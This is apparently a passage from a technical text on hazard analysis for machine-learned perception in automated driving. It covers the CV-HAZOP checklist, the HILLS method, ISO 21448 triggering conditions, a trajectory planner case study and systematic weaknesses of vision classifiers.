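How much a visual hazard matters depends on the algorithm. On KITTI, the PatchMatch algorithm's error rate was 2.23 times as high in the marked areas as in whole images, while another algorithm's was only 1.05 times as high. A checklist of physical conditions can suggest what may be hard for a learned detector, but somebody still has to measure how often a given network fails under those conditions.

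### How later users changed the checklist

Two years later, in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) criticized the original list because its entries were so general that different analysts understood the same one in considerably different ways. They rewrote the list for stereo vision as descriptions of test images. After leaving out most of the entries about time, they started with about 750, discarded those that did not apply and merged duplicates, which left 117. In the full list, published as *Supplemental Material* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017), the general entry "focused beam" became a headlight scene in which only a small part is well lit and large parts are underexposed.

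In 2015 the group proposed measuring a test set by the share of relevant visual hazards it contains. But experts found 289 relevant entries for stereo vision in 2015, compared with 117 in the 2017 list, so the percentage depends partly on how finely the analysts divide the list. The measure also gives a rare optical effect the same weight as low contrast, which drivers meet every day. It is still useful for finding gaps. The 2017 group searched the Middlebury and KITTI collections and three others, and found usable examples of 48 of the 117 entries and none at all for 50. The missing images included a lens with dried mud on it, a cracked lens, and a cloud of pollen or small leaves in front of the scene, all of which a car could well encounter.

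The 2017 study also included a learned algorithm, MC-CNN, a neural network that its developers had trained on KITTI images. For every algorithm, including this network, images with a visual hazard were over-represented among the difficult ones in every collection. This is some evidence that situations found by thinking about light and lenses are also difficult for learned components. But the analysts had generally looked for one image per entry, and Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that representative statistics need more than one data point. They recommend test images in which a single visual hazard gets gradually stronger until the algorithm fails.

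A simulator can produce such series of images. *UnrealStereo* (2016) describes a tool that lets researchers control the hazardous factors in a virtual scene and automatically marks the affected areas, so experts do not have to outline them by hand. Since SMIRK runs only in a simulator, its developers could do something similar for pedestrians.

The checklist has also shaped new collections of real images. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023) describes WildDash, a collection of road scenes for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class such as "road" or "person". According to the summary of a talk at the research laboratory Naver Labs Europe, researchers can use WildDash to measure an algorithm's robustness to individual visual hazards. It goes further than the 2015 test by giving results for each condition, but these cover only WildDash's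 images and task, so SMIRK's makers would have to collect their own figures for pedestrians.

Zendel's group also included "negative" tests in WildDash. These images are so poor that the algorithm should fail, but in a defined way, such as by marking an area as invalid. SMIRK has no such response for a missed pedestrian.

### From checklist entries to requirements

Engineers can also use the checklist to write requirements for a detector. One entry, "no" applied to the reflectance of an object, describes a well-lit scene with a very dark object that shows neither texture nor shading. For SMIRK, the object could be a pedestrian dressed in black. The detector could then be required to miss at most 7% of such pedestrians within 50 metres, the limit that already applies to pedestrians in general. To test this, the makers could darken the clothes step by step in simulated scenes and count the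 misses at each step.

The entry supplies only the condition to vary, so the team has to use knowledge of the road and the whole vehicle to decide how dark the clothes may get and how many misses are acceptable. Before that, the team has to remove many entries. One later user, who worked with image transformations, published a copy of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* that uses one colour for transformations that have no bearing on safety and another for entries that do not fit the approach. For SMIRK, the team could set aside fog, rain and low sun because they lie outside the operational design domain, as long as something prevents the car from using the function in those conditions.

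About 50 of the checklist's roughly 1,470 numbered rows concern the "models" an algorithm uses, and several of these are about training. For the guide word "other than", the analysts listed wrong labels in the training data. For "before", they listed training that stops too early, so that the algorithm learns only some of the relevant situations. For "after", they listed a system that keeps learning in use and gradually comes to treat a recurring critical situation as normal. For "part of", they listed a trained model that covers too few variants of a task.

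This last row is the closest either method comes to covering the absence of children from SMIRK's training data. It might prompt someone to ask which variants the data include, but it doesn't list children or any other group, so the team still needs somebody who knows the data.

### HILLS: nodes for development and for the network itself

Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, address a problem that also arises in the SMIRK worksheet. When an analysis of the whole system arrives at "misclassification", many of the remedies involve how developers built and trained the network, which none of the system's nodes covers. Their method, HILLS, adds nodes for this development work. They tried it on an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a dock. The vehicle's camera feeds a YOLO-family detector, like SMIRK's,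 and the vehicle plans its path from the positions the detector outputs.

HILLS divides the 11 nodes among three levels:

| Level | Nodes |
|---|---|
| System | User; hardware components; data transmission |
| Development of the model | Data collection; labelling; data preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; model deployment; localisation |
| Inside the model | Feature extraction; object detection |

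Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers. For a network of up to five layers, each layer becomes a node. A larger network is divided into blocks of layers. Localisation is oddly placed, since the vehicle estimates positions while driving, not during development.

At the development level, Qi and colleagues keep "more" and "less" but apply them to amounts of data, and use "part of" for an incomplete definition or setting. They also add five guide words for the two lower levels:

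- "Wrong" means a wrong setting or data value.
- "Invalid" means a data value or flow that is not valid, perhaps because it conflicts with another component.
- "Incomplete" means that part of a data value is missing.
- "Perturbed" means that an outside attacker has altered the data.
- "Incapable" means that somebody cannot label part of the data.

Qi and colleagues call what they find at the lower levels "latent hazards", because a bad label cannot hurt anyone until the vehicle acts on the result. They record attacks separately, as threats. ISO 21448 excludes attacks, so a car maker would normally analyse that part of HILLS under a security standard. These rows come from their study:

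| Level | Node | Deviation | Result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data transmission | No action | Vehicle strays off its path | No data from the sensor for a moment | Acoustic guidance as a second source |
| Development | Labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | Human mistake | Check labels; keep accuracy for critical objects above X |
| Development | Data collection | Attacked | Poisoned data | Contaminated input data | Check where the data came from |
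| Inside | Feature extraction | Imprecise extraction | Wrong outputs | Too few layers | More layers |
| Inside | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Loss of image information | Unsuitable setting in a pooling layer | Choose another type of pooling |

A pooling layer shrinks the array of numbers that passes through it, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each small square.

The development rows improve on "misclassification" because a team can inspect a sample of labels, count and correct the mistakes, and trace where the data came from. The rows are still vague about the effect, since "low prediction accuracy" doesn't specify which objects the detector gets wrong. Somebody also still has to set the number that "X" stands for in the remedy.

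The rows about the inside of the model are much weaker. Nobody specified what "precise" feature extraction would be for any particular image, so a team can recognise imprecise extraction only by the wrong outputs that the row lists as its result. The row gives too few layers as the cause, and its remedy, adding layers, only restates that cause. Developers already choose the number of layers by comparing measured accuracy, and a larger network may make different mistakes once trained. Developers can check for the problem in another row, where the learning rate is so large that parts of the network output zero for every input. But none of these rows identifies a situation in which the vehicle would hit the dock.

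Qi and colleagues partly allow for this. They assume that problems are easier to fix at the higher levels, and they let a team stop the analysis before it reaches the inside of the model if the team has already found and mitigated all hazards. Most teams would do well to take that option.

### Links between the levels

A safety analysis also has to connect development to what happens at sea. HILLS uses the guide words to do this. If the same word occurs at two levels, the analyst asks whether one deviation causes the other. For example, "no localisation" at the development level might be connected with "no action" at the system level. Related words, such as "no" and "part of", may also indicate a link.

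This rule depends on which words the analysts choose. For SMIRK, the important link might be between "wrong label" in the training data and "no detection" on the road, which have no word in common. Qi and colleagues concede that choosing guide words is quite subjective and that their rule works only in the ideal case where analysts use identical ones. They are also unclear about the direction of the link. They attribute system hazards to problems in development, but elsewhere suggest that a deviation at the higher level may be the main reason for a problem at the lower one.

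Qi and colleagues also propose a numerical version, a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table giving each effect's probability for every combination of its causes. The published fragment covers some security threats, their causes and their mitigations, but its probabilities are only illustrative. Real ones would have to come from knowledge of the system and from experts. For SMIRK, someone would have to state how much more often the detector misses a pedestrian if, say, 2% of the training labels are wrong. An expert could hardly know this, but the developers could find out by corrupting 2% of the labels, retraining the detector and counting the misses. Qi and colleagues call the practical use of such networks in HILLS an open challenge.

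The HILLS paper mainly claims that its method complements HAZOP by identifying hazards and security threats related to machine learning, and that it is the first HAZOP-like method to explicitly consider the internal behaviour of a learned model. Neither claim amounts to full coverage. The rows above support the first claim. The second needs some qualification, because the CV-HAZOP checklist already had rows on wrong labels and insufficient training, though it had no separate level for them.

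Qi and colleagues compare HILLS with other methods only through discussion. They consider HAZOP easier to carry out and communicate than system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a popular alternative that looks for unsafe control actions, such as a brake command that comes too late. But they did not apply STPA or an ordinary HAZOP to the same vehicle and count what each found. Guiochet could compare HAZOP-UML with an earlier workshop on the same walker, so the evidence for HAZOP-UML is thin but better than the evidence for HILLS.

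### More specific causes for a missed pedestrian

A team could use both sets of prompts to fill in the "no" row of the SMIRK worksheet. The following entries are again an illustration and not the record of a study:

| Prompt | Possible cause of a missed pedestrian | Check |
|---|---|---|
| CV-HAZOP: "no", reflectance of an object | The pedestrian wears black and shows no texture | Simulate figures in black and count the misses |
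| CV-HAZOP: "where else", position of a light source | The sun is lower than in the training images | Confirm that the function is unavailable in low sun |
| CV-HAZOP: "part of", models | The training data contain three adults and no children | Count the misses separately for each figure |
| HILLS: "wrong", labelling | Boxes in some training images are missing or misplaced | Inspect a random sample of labels |
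| HILLS: "less", data collection | Few training images show a pedestrian far away | Count training images by distance |

The team can do all of these checks without understanding the numbers inside the network, but each cause is still a guess until the team has compared miss rates. The table has no entry from HILLS's level inside the model because the published rows from that level mostly lead back to adjusting the network. A team short of time could start with the labels and the distances, which it can check without running new simulations.

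## Finding triggering conditions under ISO 21448

A team can use guide words to identify that a low sun or black clothing might make a detector miss a pedestrian. Guide words don't show whether the miss would lead to an accident, or what the developers should change. ISO 21448 describes a process for determining both. The team specifies the function, identifies how the vehicle could behave dangerously, looks for the limitations and conditions that could cause this behaviour, and changes the design if the risk is too high.

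### The workflow in clauses 5 to 8

Borg and colleagues drew a simplified flow chart of the process, based on a draft of the standard. The table below combines their chart with the clause headings from the 2022 edition.

| Clause | What goes in | What the team decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Specification and design | The intended function and the known limits of sensors and software | What the system should do, where it should work, and how the design allows for the known limits | A specification and a design |
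| 6. Hazards | The specification | Which behaviours of the vehicle could cause harm, and whether the risk is already reasonable | A list of hazards with risk ratings, and acceptance criteria |
| 7. Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions | The hazards and the design | Whether the system responds acceptably to each triggering condition | A list of potential insufficiencies and conditions, with a verdict on each response |
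| 8. Functional modification | The responses the team found unacceptable | Which change reduces the risk enough | A modified function and an updated specification |

The analysis can end early at two points. If the team judges a risk reasonable in clause 6, it records the risk as acceptable and does not look for causes. If it judges in clause 7 that the system copes with a triggering condition, it goes on to testing without changing the design. A mistake in clause 6 is harder to notice, because nobody then looks for triggering conditions. SMIRK's operational design domain contains no other traffic, so its makers might well accept the risk of a needless emergency stop. If they later allowed other cars on the road, they would have to repeat the clause 6 evaluation.

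Clause 8 covers four main kinds of measure. For an emergency brake, a system modification could be a better camera, and a functional restriction could switch the brake off in conditions it cannot handle. The car could also hand authority back to the driver, or the maker could add a measure against foreseeable misuse, such as a check that the driver is watching the road. The team must add each change to the specification and analyse the changed parts again. These clauses deal with scenarios the team can name, while later ones cover testing, unknown scenarios and monitoring after sale.

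### Using a HAZOP to identify hazards

A HAZOP fits best into the hazard identification step of clause 6. The team can apply guide words to the intended function, "brake for a pedestrian", or reuse the results of a HAZOP on the software. The eight rows of the SMIRK worksheet lead to only two kinds of hazardous behaviour. In four rows the car brakes too late, too little or not at all, and in the other four it brakes unnecessarily.

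The vague causes in that worksheet hardly matter for clause 6, where the team needs to know what the vehicle might do and who could get hurt. It can leave the causes to clause 7. A HAZOP is therefore most useful for a learned component in clause 6, because the team can consider the component's output without explaining how the component produced it.

HAZOP alone does not meet all the requirements of the clause. The team still has to combine each hazardous behaviour with traffic situations, since a needless stop is much more dangerous with a lorry close behind. It also has to rate the risk and set an acceptance criterion. The team can use other methods instead of HAZOP to identify the hazards. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448, for example, has an annex section on applying system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

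### Risk ratings and components without an integrity level

Car makers already rate risks on three scales under ISO 26262. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening and possibly fatal injuries. Exposure, the probability of the situation, runs from E1 to E4. Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. A table converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, and higher levels require more rigorous protection against faults. Combinations below level A get the label QM (quality management), which means the component needs no integrity level.

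In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue that developers often wrongly exempt QM components from SOTIF analysis. Their example is a level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned component checks whether the car is on a suitable road. Suppose the car is on a similar road near a motorway, and the component wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

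| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S2 | S2 |
| Exposure | E2 | Not part of this rating |
| Controllability | C2 | C2 |
| Result | QM, no integrity level | Assess the residual risk |

Under ISO 21448, the team has to assess the residual risk because severity and controllability are both above zero. (Abbaspour and colleagues sometimes write that either one is enough, but their worked example uses both.) The results differ because of exposure. With the same severity and controllability, a rating of E3 would have given ASIL A, and E4 would have given ASIL B. The component needs no integrity level only because the team judged the situation improbable. Under ISO 21448, the team keeps a rare hazard in the analysis at this stage and accounts for its rarity later, when estimating the residual risk.

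The ISO 26262 analysis in the example also treats the driver as responsible for switching the function on only where it is safe. That is a weak safeguard when the car has offered the function, because the offer suggests that it is safe to use and few drivers will know its limits well enough to tell otherwise. The example also shows a difficulty with functional restrictions in clause 8. Limiting a function to motorways reduces the risk only as far as the car can recognise a motorway, which here depends on a learned component.

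The central argument is sound, because an integrity level concerns only protection against faults. It is less clear how much risk developers overlook in practice. Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, assumed that the residual risk in their example was too high without measuring it, and they give no figures on how many developers make the mistake.

The requirements they derive, which they call a proof of concept, show how easily numerical targets for a learned component can conflict. One requirement is for at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another is for the component to compute its confidence at least five times a second. If each computation counts as a classification, there are 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors instead of one.

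### From triggering condition to harm

In Clause 7, the analysis moves from what the vehicle might do to why it might do it. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, illustrate the causal chain with a car that automatically keeps its lane and its distance, but whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends.

1. A triggering condition occurs in the scenario: a slower car is ahead on a bend.
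2. The condition activates a functional insufficiency in one element, the radar's narrow field of view.
3. The element's output is wrong or late. Here the radar detects the slower car late.
4. The vehicle behaves hazardously by braking too late.
5. Harm follows if the circumstances allow it. The gap is too short, and the car runs into the one ahead.

On a straight road the same radar detects the same car in time. The team can try to interrupt this sequence of events at several points, for example with a radar with a wider field of view, a lower speed on bends or a longer following distance.

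An insufficiency of specification and a performance insufficiency can produce the same chain. To tell them apart, an analyst can ask whether an element that met its specification perfectly would still cause the hazardous behaviour. If nobody specified that the radar must cover bends, a radar that met its specification perfectly would still fail, so the specification needs to change. The radar itself needs to change if the specification covers bends and the radar falls short of it.

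This test works less well for a learned component. SMIRK's written requirements cover pedestrians of any size, so a missed child would be a performance insufficiency. But the detector learned from images rather than the requirements, and those images included no children. The images are in effect a second specification that omits children. ISO's prompts for analysing planning software include known insufficiencies in the specification of machine learning, so a team has at least one reason to check the training data as well as the written requirements.

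Misuse can also trigger hazardous behaviour or make its consequences worse. ISO's 2021 draft separated direct from indirect misuse, and clause 7 of the published edition keeps both terms. Direct misuse leads to hazardous behaviour and counts as a triggering condition. For instance, a driver may think a function is on when it is off. Indirect misuse leaves the driver unable to control hazardous behaviour that has another cause. For SMIRK, the main indirect misuse would be a driver trusting the brake and looking at a phone, which removes the only safeguard against a missed pedestrian.

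The standard excludes deliberate abuse. The draft's example is a driver who attaches a substitute hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands. A manufacturer can foresee this, so whether an action is excluded depends more on the driver's intention than on how predictable the action is.

### Where to start looking

ISO 21448 suggests a list of analysis methods for finding insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Conrad and Schildbach judged ten of them relevant to their case, software that plans a car's path. The examples in the right-hand column illustrate how the ten could apply to an emergency brake like SMIRK.

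| Subject of the analysis | Example for an emergency brake |
|---|---|
| Requirements | They leave out people who sit or lie on the road |
| Operational design domain, use cases and scenarios | A pedestrian crosses as daylight fades |
| Boundary values | The car drives at 70 km/h and the pedestrian runs at nearly 15 km/h |
| Functional dependencies | The detector receives no image until the radar has found an object |
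| Common triggering conditions | Glare is a known problem for cameras in other systems |
| Field experience and lessons learnt | Drivers of an earlier model reported needless braking |
| System architecture, including redundancies | Both learned models use the same camera |
| Algorithms and their outputs or decisions | The confidence value stays just below the threshold |
| External and internal interfaces | The brake manager receives two detections when it expects one |
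| Actuators and their limitations | The brakes need more distance on a wet road |

For planning software, ISO 21448 adds more specific prompts, such as road infrastructure, the behaviour of other drivers and known limitations of planning algorithms. Separate subclauses deal with sensors and actuators and with misuse.

A team can start from a known insufficiency and ask which conditions would trigger it. For example, an engineer who knows the radar's field of view can calculate which bends are too tight. This produces precise conditions but doesn't reveal unknown insufficiencies. The team can also start from scenarios, going through roads, weather and traffic and asking how the system would respond. This can reveal unknown insufficiencies, but it also produces many conditions that may be harmless.

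Starting from limitations is more efficient when an engineer can state them. For a learned detector the team often can't, so it will have to rely mostly on scenarios, some of which can come from the CV-HAZOP checklist. The team should still use the few limitations it does know, such as the camera's low resolution.

### Which methods researchers use

Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, searched six databases and other sources for work on SOTIF in automated driving. From 1,014 search results they selected 51 papers published between 2018 and 2023. Their comparison covers 14 approaches or groups of approaches, including these:

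- STPA, for which they cite three papers. One of the three derives safety requirements for learned perception.
- Bayesian networks and other probabilistic models, which researchers use to calculate hazard rates or represent uncertainty.
- Scenario-based methods, such as generating test scenarios with genetic algorithms or building causal models to find critical ones.
- Methods specific to machine learning, such as detecting inputs unlike the training data.
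- Monitoring while the car drives, for instance of the weather and of whether the car is still inside its operational design domain.

The comparison has no entry for HAZOP, which suggests that SOTIF researchers have put more effort into other methods. It does not show that car makers avoid HAZOP, because the review covers published research and its search terms required a mention of automated driving. The review does include a paper that extended fault trees and event trees, both older than SOTIF, to automated driving.

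The review gives little help in choosing between the methods. Patel and colleagues found no unified criteria for evaluating SOTIF measures and report that many proposals still need validation in real traffic. STPA requires expertise in modelling control structures, and Bayesian networks need data that teams often lack. Researchers also apply the basic terms differently. Conrad and Schildbach reused conditions from an earlier STPA study of lane keeping, but remarked that some did not seem to be triggering conditions as the standard defines them.

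### A full application: the trajectory planner

Conrad and Schildbach applied clauses 5 to 8 to a trajectory planner, the software that decides where a car should drive over the next few seconds. The planner uses model predictive control. Every 50 milliseconds, it predicts the car's motion over the next six seconds with a set of equations and searches for the best path that avoids collisions and keeps to the traffic rules. The best path is the one with the lowest total penalty for slow progress, distance from the lane centre, closeness to obstacles and strong steering or braking.

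Because a supplier could sell such a planner to several car makers, Conrad and Schildbach treated it as an "element out of context", in the standard's terms. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the rest of the car, and each car maker has to check that they hold. The planner had to work on German motorways in functions from level 2, with a supervising driver, to level 4, without one. Conrad and Schildbach considered two hazards, leaving the lane and colliding with a vehicle or obstacle, and wrote requirements for the planner, such as delivering each new path within 30 milliseconds.

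They applied six methods from the general list and one of the prompts for planning software. These produced 14 numbered insufficiencies and 40 numbered triggering conditions, many with several variants. The table gives a selection, with the proposed changes.

| Triggering condition | Insufficiency | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| A stationary obstacle lies just beyond the six-second horizon, and the car cannot steer around it | The horizon is too short for a full stop | Limit the speed |
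| Traffic jams, and drivers must clear a lane for ambulances | The planner cannot do this | Add a driving mode, which the rest of the car must request |
| Water, ice or oil suddenly reduces grip | The simple tyre model no longer holds, so the car can't follow the planned path | Switch to a better tyre model; exclude temperatures below 4 °C |
| A faster car cuts in and violates the safety distance | No path satisfies all constraints | Temporarily relax the distance rule |
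| Side wind hits the car, or lane markings disappear | The planner and the controller that follows its path may cause oscillations | Keep the first four steps of the previous path |
| Another driver follows too closely | The planner ignores traffic behind it | Penalise hard braking |
| None known | The solver finds no path although one may exist | Use a backup planner with a different solver |

The first row shows how exact such an analysis can be. A car that brakes at a constant rate a takes v/a seconds to stop from speed v. To stop within the six-second horizon, it must therefore drive no faster than

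v_max = 6 s · a.

At 130 km/h, the highest speed in the original domain, the car must brake at about 6 m/s², which is realistic on a dry road. But the original domain also allowed a friction coefficient as low as 0.15, at which a car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s². This lowers the maximum speed to roughly 32 km/h. Conrad and Schildbach made the permitted speed depend on how hard the car can brake on the road, and proposed raising the lowest permitted friction.

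Their changes also show why the process goes back to the specification, since a fix can introduce new risks. Keeping the first four steps of the previous path should prevent oscillations, but it delays the planner's reaction to a sudden obstacle by 200 milliseconds. They accept this delay because human drivers typically take 600 to 1,000 milliseconds to react. The backup planner also creates a risk that the system might switch back and forth between the two planners.

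The study is a useful worked example, but it does not measure how complete the method is. Conrad and Schildbach did the analysis largely on paper. They suspect that certain pairs of extreme values, such as the strongest permitted side wind on the most steeply banked road, would make the planner fail, but say that only a large simulation study could confirm this. For deadlocks where it is unclear who has right of way, they rely on planning methods that are still being researched. Their analysis did not cover misuse.

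Some of the insufficiencies are also vague. One of them, "unusual, illegal, counter-intuitive, or dangerous maneuvers", is attached to conditions as different as a wrong-way driver and the end of a motorway. It describes what the car does but gives little indication of why, much like "misclassification" in a HAZOP worksheet.

### Why a learned detector is harder

The planner is easier to analyse than a learned detector because its developers wrote down its limits. The design specifies a six-second horizon, so an engineer can calculate the speeds and road surfaces for which it is too short. An engineer can also read the tyre model's assumptions and check them against loads, cornering and ice. SMIRK's detector has no parameter for the lowest sun angle at which it still recognises a pedestrian, so its developers can only find that limit by measuring it.

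The planner also reports many of its own failures. Its solver returns one of four codes, which show whether it found an optimal path, found a merely acceptable one, established that no path satisfies the constraints, or stopped without an answer. A backup can take over when the code indicates a failure. But a detector that misses a pedestrian returns the same output as it would for an empty road. SMIRK's anomaly detector can't catch the miss, because it never receives that image.

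Some uncertainty remains even with written equations. The last row of the planner table has no known triggering condition, because a numerical solver can fail for reasons its users can't predict. Conrad and Schildbach also assumed that the planner receives correct information about the road and other traffic, within stated tolerances, so their analysis leaves out the errors a learned detector would pass on to it. When they looked at worn lane markings and low sunlight, they could not say whether the problem would arise in the planner or elsewhere in the car.

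### An illustrated chain for the emergency brake

The following chain of events is hypothetical and does not come from a test of SMIRK, whose operational design domain requires the sun to be overhead. Suppose a car with a similar braking system is driving towards a low sun at 70 km/h, and a pedestrian is standing in its lane.

| Link | In this example |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The low sun is directly behind the pedestrian |
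| Functional insufficiency | The camera cannot capture both the bright sky and the dark figure, and the detector does not recognise the faint outline |
| Element output | The detector reports no pedestrian, image after image |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car starts to brake only when trees shade the lens, 15 metres from the pedestrian |
| Harm | The car hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h |

The impact speed is based on the earlier worksheet's braking rate of 8 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 23.6 metres. If the trees had shaded the lens 25 metres from the pedestrian, the car would have stopped in time, despite all the earlier misses. A team that recorded only "low sun" would therefore leave out part of the explanation, the distance at which the glare ends.

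In clause 7 the team would have to decide whether this response is acceptable. The triggering condition weakens both the detector and its only safeguard, a driver who must brake while looking into the same sun, so the team should not rate controllability as it would on a cloudy day. For the same reason, handing control back to the driver would be a poor choice in clause 8.

Two other measures look better. The makers could switch the function off when the sun is low and ahead, which the car can calculate from the time, its position and its heading. Drivers would then have to know that they have no emergency brake on some evenings. Alternatively, the makers could fit a camera that can capture stronger contrasts and add backlit pedestrians to the training images. They would then have to test the retrained detector in the other conditions as well, because retraining changes parameters that the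 detector uses for every image.

Either way, the team needs to know how low the sun has to be before the detector fails. A formula supplied the limit for the planner's horizon, but to find the detector's limit, the developers would have to simulate the same scene at many sun heights and count the misses at each one. The misses may also depend on clothing, posture and background, so a single sun height may not separate safe scenes from dangerous ones.

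## Learned errors that cannot be traced to a listed condition

Low sun makes a pedestrian detector more likely to miss someone, but the detector still finds most pedestrians in low sun and misses some at noon. A list of triggering conditions therefore accounts for only part of a learned component's errors, and most of the misses could remain even after a team has addressed every condition on its list.

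### A condition that only raises the error rate

In an invented example, a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in low sun and 1% otherwise, and low sun makes up 4% of encounters. In 10,000 encounters this gives:

| | Encounters | Miss rate | Misses | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 400 | 5% | 20 | 17% |
| All other conditions | 9,600 | 1% | 96 | 83% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.16% | 116 | 100% |

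If the makers switch the function off in low sun, they remove 20 of the detector's 116 misses and leave the other 96, or about 83%. If they retrain the detector until low sun is no harder than other light, it will still miss about four pedestrians in low sun, and the total will fall to 100. Low sun is still worth fixing because it makes a miss five times as likely, but neither fix reduces the 96 misses that aren't linked to any condition.

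Even a miss in low sun may have another cause. At the normal rate, the detector would have missed about four of those 400 pedestrians anyway, so an investigator can't be sure that the sun caused any particular miss. Those four misses would come from other differences between the images, such as the pedestrian's posture or the background, which "low sun" does not describe.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, found the same pattern in a real classifier. They tested a widely used neural network on the 202,599 pictures in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits. The right answer was always "person", and the network gave it for 94.44% of the pictures. For people who wore a hat and were not bald, it was wrong 44% of the time, about eight times its average error rate. These people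 appear in fewer than 5% of the pictures, but the published figures imply that they account for about 38% of the errors. Correcting all of those errors would still leave about 62% of the total.

### Features that nobody lists

A team listing conditions that make people hard to detect would probably start with darkness, distance and people hidden behind cars, and would be less likely to think of a hat in a well-lit portrait. The network often classified portraits of people in hats as "artifact", a category for man-made objects. Gannamaneni and colleagues think it probably treated the hat as the main subject. They could check for hats because "wearing a hat" is one of the 40 attributes labelled in CelebA. Without that label, the errors would have looked unrelated.

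Some of these features are spurious correlations, which accompany the right answer in the training data without being part of it. If most pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings, a detector may rely on the stripes and do worse on a plain road. Researchers study this with Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is a misleading clue. The difficult pictures show water birds on land and land birds on water.

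In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected the mistakes four object detectors made on street scenes, everyday photographs and faces. Consistent sources of error included dumpsters that look like trucks and suitcases that will not close. A team could add both to a list after seeing the errors, but no guide word would naturally lead it to consider an overfull suitcase beforehand.

An error may also depend on something people can't see. Engineers can compute invisible changes to an image that make a network misclassify it, and the camera itself adds a little random noise to every image. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, note that a missed detection may be due to particular noise, or to a general appearance of the scene that is hard to put into words. Computed changes are the worst case, though, so they don't show how often ordinary camera noise makes a detector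 miss a pedestrian.

To prove that one feature caused a miss, developers need a second image that differs from the first only in that feature. SMIRK's developers could produce one because their simulator can change a jacket and nothing else. Czarnecki and Kuwajima warn that this may be infeasible with recordings from real roads. Adding a condition such as fog to a whole set of images and measuring how the error rate changes is easier, but this works only for conditions that developers have named and can simulate.

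### Conditions in combination

The network's error rate was 69% for women in hats, compared with 44% for all pictures with hats. The 2,947 pictures of women in hats make up 1.5% of the collection but about 18% of the errors. A team that tested for hats without also looking at gender would have underestimated the error rate for women in hats, so combinations of attributes need testing too.

The number of possible groups grows quickly. Nine yes-or-no conditions give 18 groups defined by one condition and 144 defined by two, 162 in all. If a group may specify any number of the nine, each condition can be present, absent or left open, which gives 3⁹ − 1 = 19,682 groups. A tenth condition roughly triples this number.

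Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, show how large the problem becomes for a single sensor. They list 22 factors that can degrade a car's camera, such as a scratched lens, ageing electronics and distortion by the windscreen, and give each two or three states. They then combine the states within each of five groups and discard combinations that make no sense:

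| Group of factors | Remaining combinations |
|---|---|
| Differences between manufactured cameras | 72 |
| Change over time | 36 |
| Usage | 108 |
| Environment | 12 |
| Interaction with other systems | 24 |

This gives 252 rows if a team treats each group separately. But a car can have an old camera, a scratched lens and a distorting windscreen at once. If the groups combine freely, there are about 80.6 million combinations, not counting differences in the pedestrian's clothes or the traffic. In a position paper without an experiment, Shahbeigi and colleagues propose turning each row into a requirement for the detector, and leave the choice of the most critical rows to future work.

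Most of the 80.6 million combinations probably don't matter. Testing pairs alone would have revealed the problem with women in hats, and Gannamaneni and colleagues limited their search to two attributes at a time. This limit is sensible, but it rests on the assumption that no important weakness needs three conditions together.

### No complete definition of a pedestrian

Both HAZOP and ISO 21448 compare what a component does with what it should do. For a pedestrian detector, this requires a definition of "pedestrian", and nobody has written a complete one. A dictionary definition such as "a person on foot" leaves many cases open, such as whether the detector should report someone on a kick scooter, a person in a wheelchair, a child on a parent's shoulders or a pair of legs visible beneath a parked van.

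*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) reports the view that nobody can fully specify a car's perception except by defining a training set. This conflicts with ISO 26262, which implicitly assumes that engineers can specify every function. The view also implies that engineers cannot fully verify perception, because they have no complete specification to check it against.

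Training examples determine how a network handles such cases, and they can be inconsistent. Inconsistent labels may have caused the hat errors. The network had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, where some pictures of people are labelled "person" and similar ones have a narrower label such as "bride" or "guitarist". "Pompadour", a hairstyle, is a category at the same level as "person", and it was one of the network's most frequent wrong answers for the portraits. A network that answers "pompadour" for a man with that hairstyle may be reproducing its training labels accurately. Like SMIRK's training images, these labels act as a second specification, which in this case conflicts with the plain meaning of "person".

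An adult walking across the road is clearly a pedestrian, so a detector that misses one has made a mistake. A written guide for the people who label the images can settle many of the less obvious cases. The difficulty of deciding what counts as an error matters most in rare cases, where one careful person could record an output as correct and another could record it as a deviation.

### STEAM: errors as sequences

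A detector's error may be harmless even when everyone agrees it is an error. As SMIRK's braking distances showed, a few missed detections matter far more close to the car than at long range. Czarnecki, of the University of Waterloo, and Kuwajima, of the car supplier Denso, argue that ISO 21448 lacks the concepts to describe this difference. Their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) adds these concepts to the standard's causal chain.

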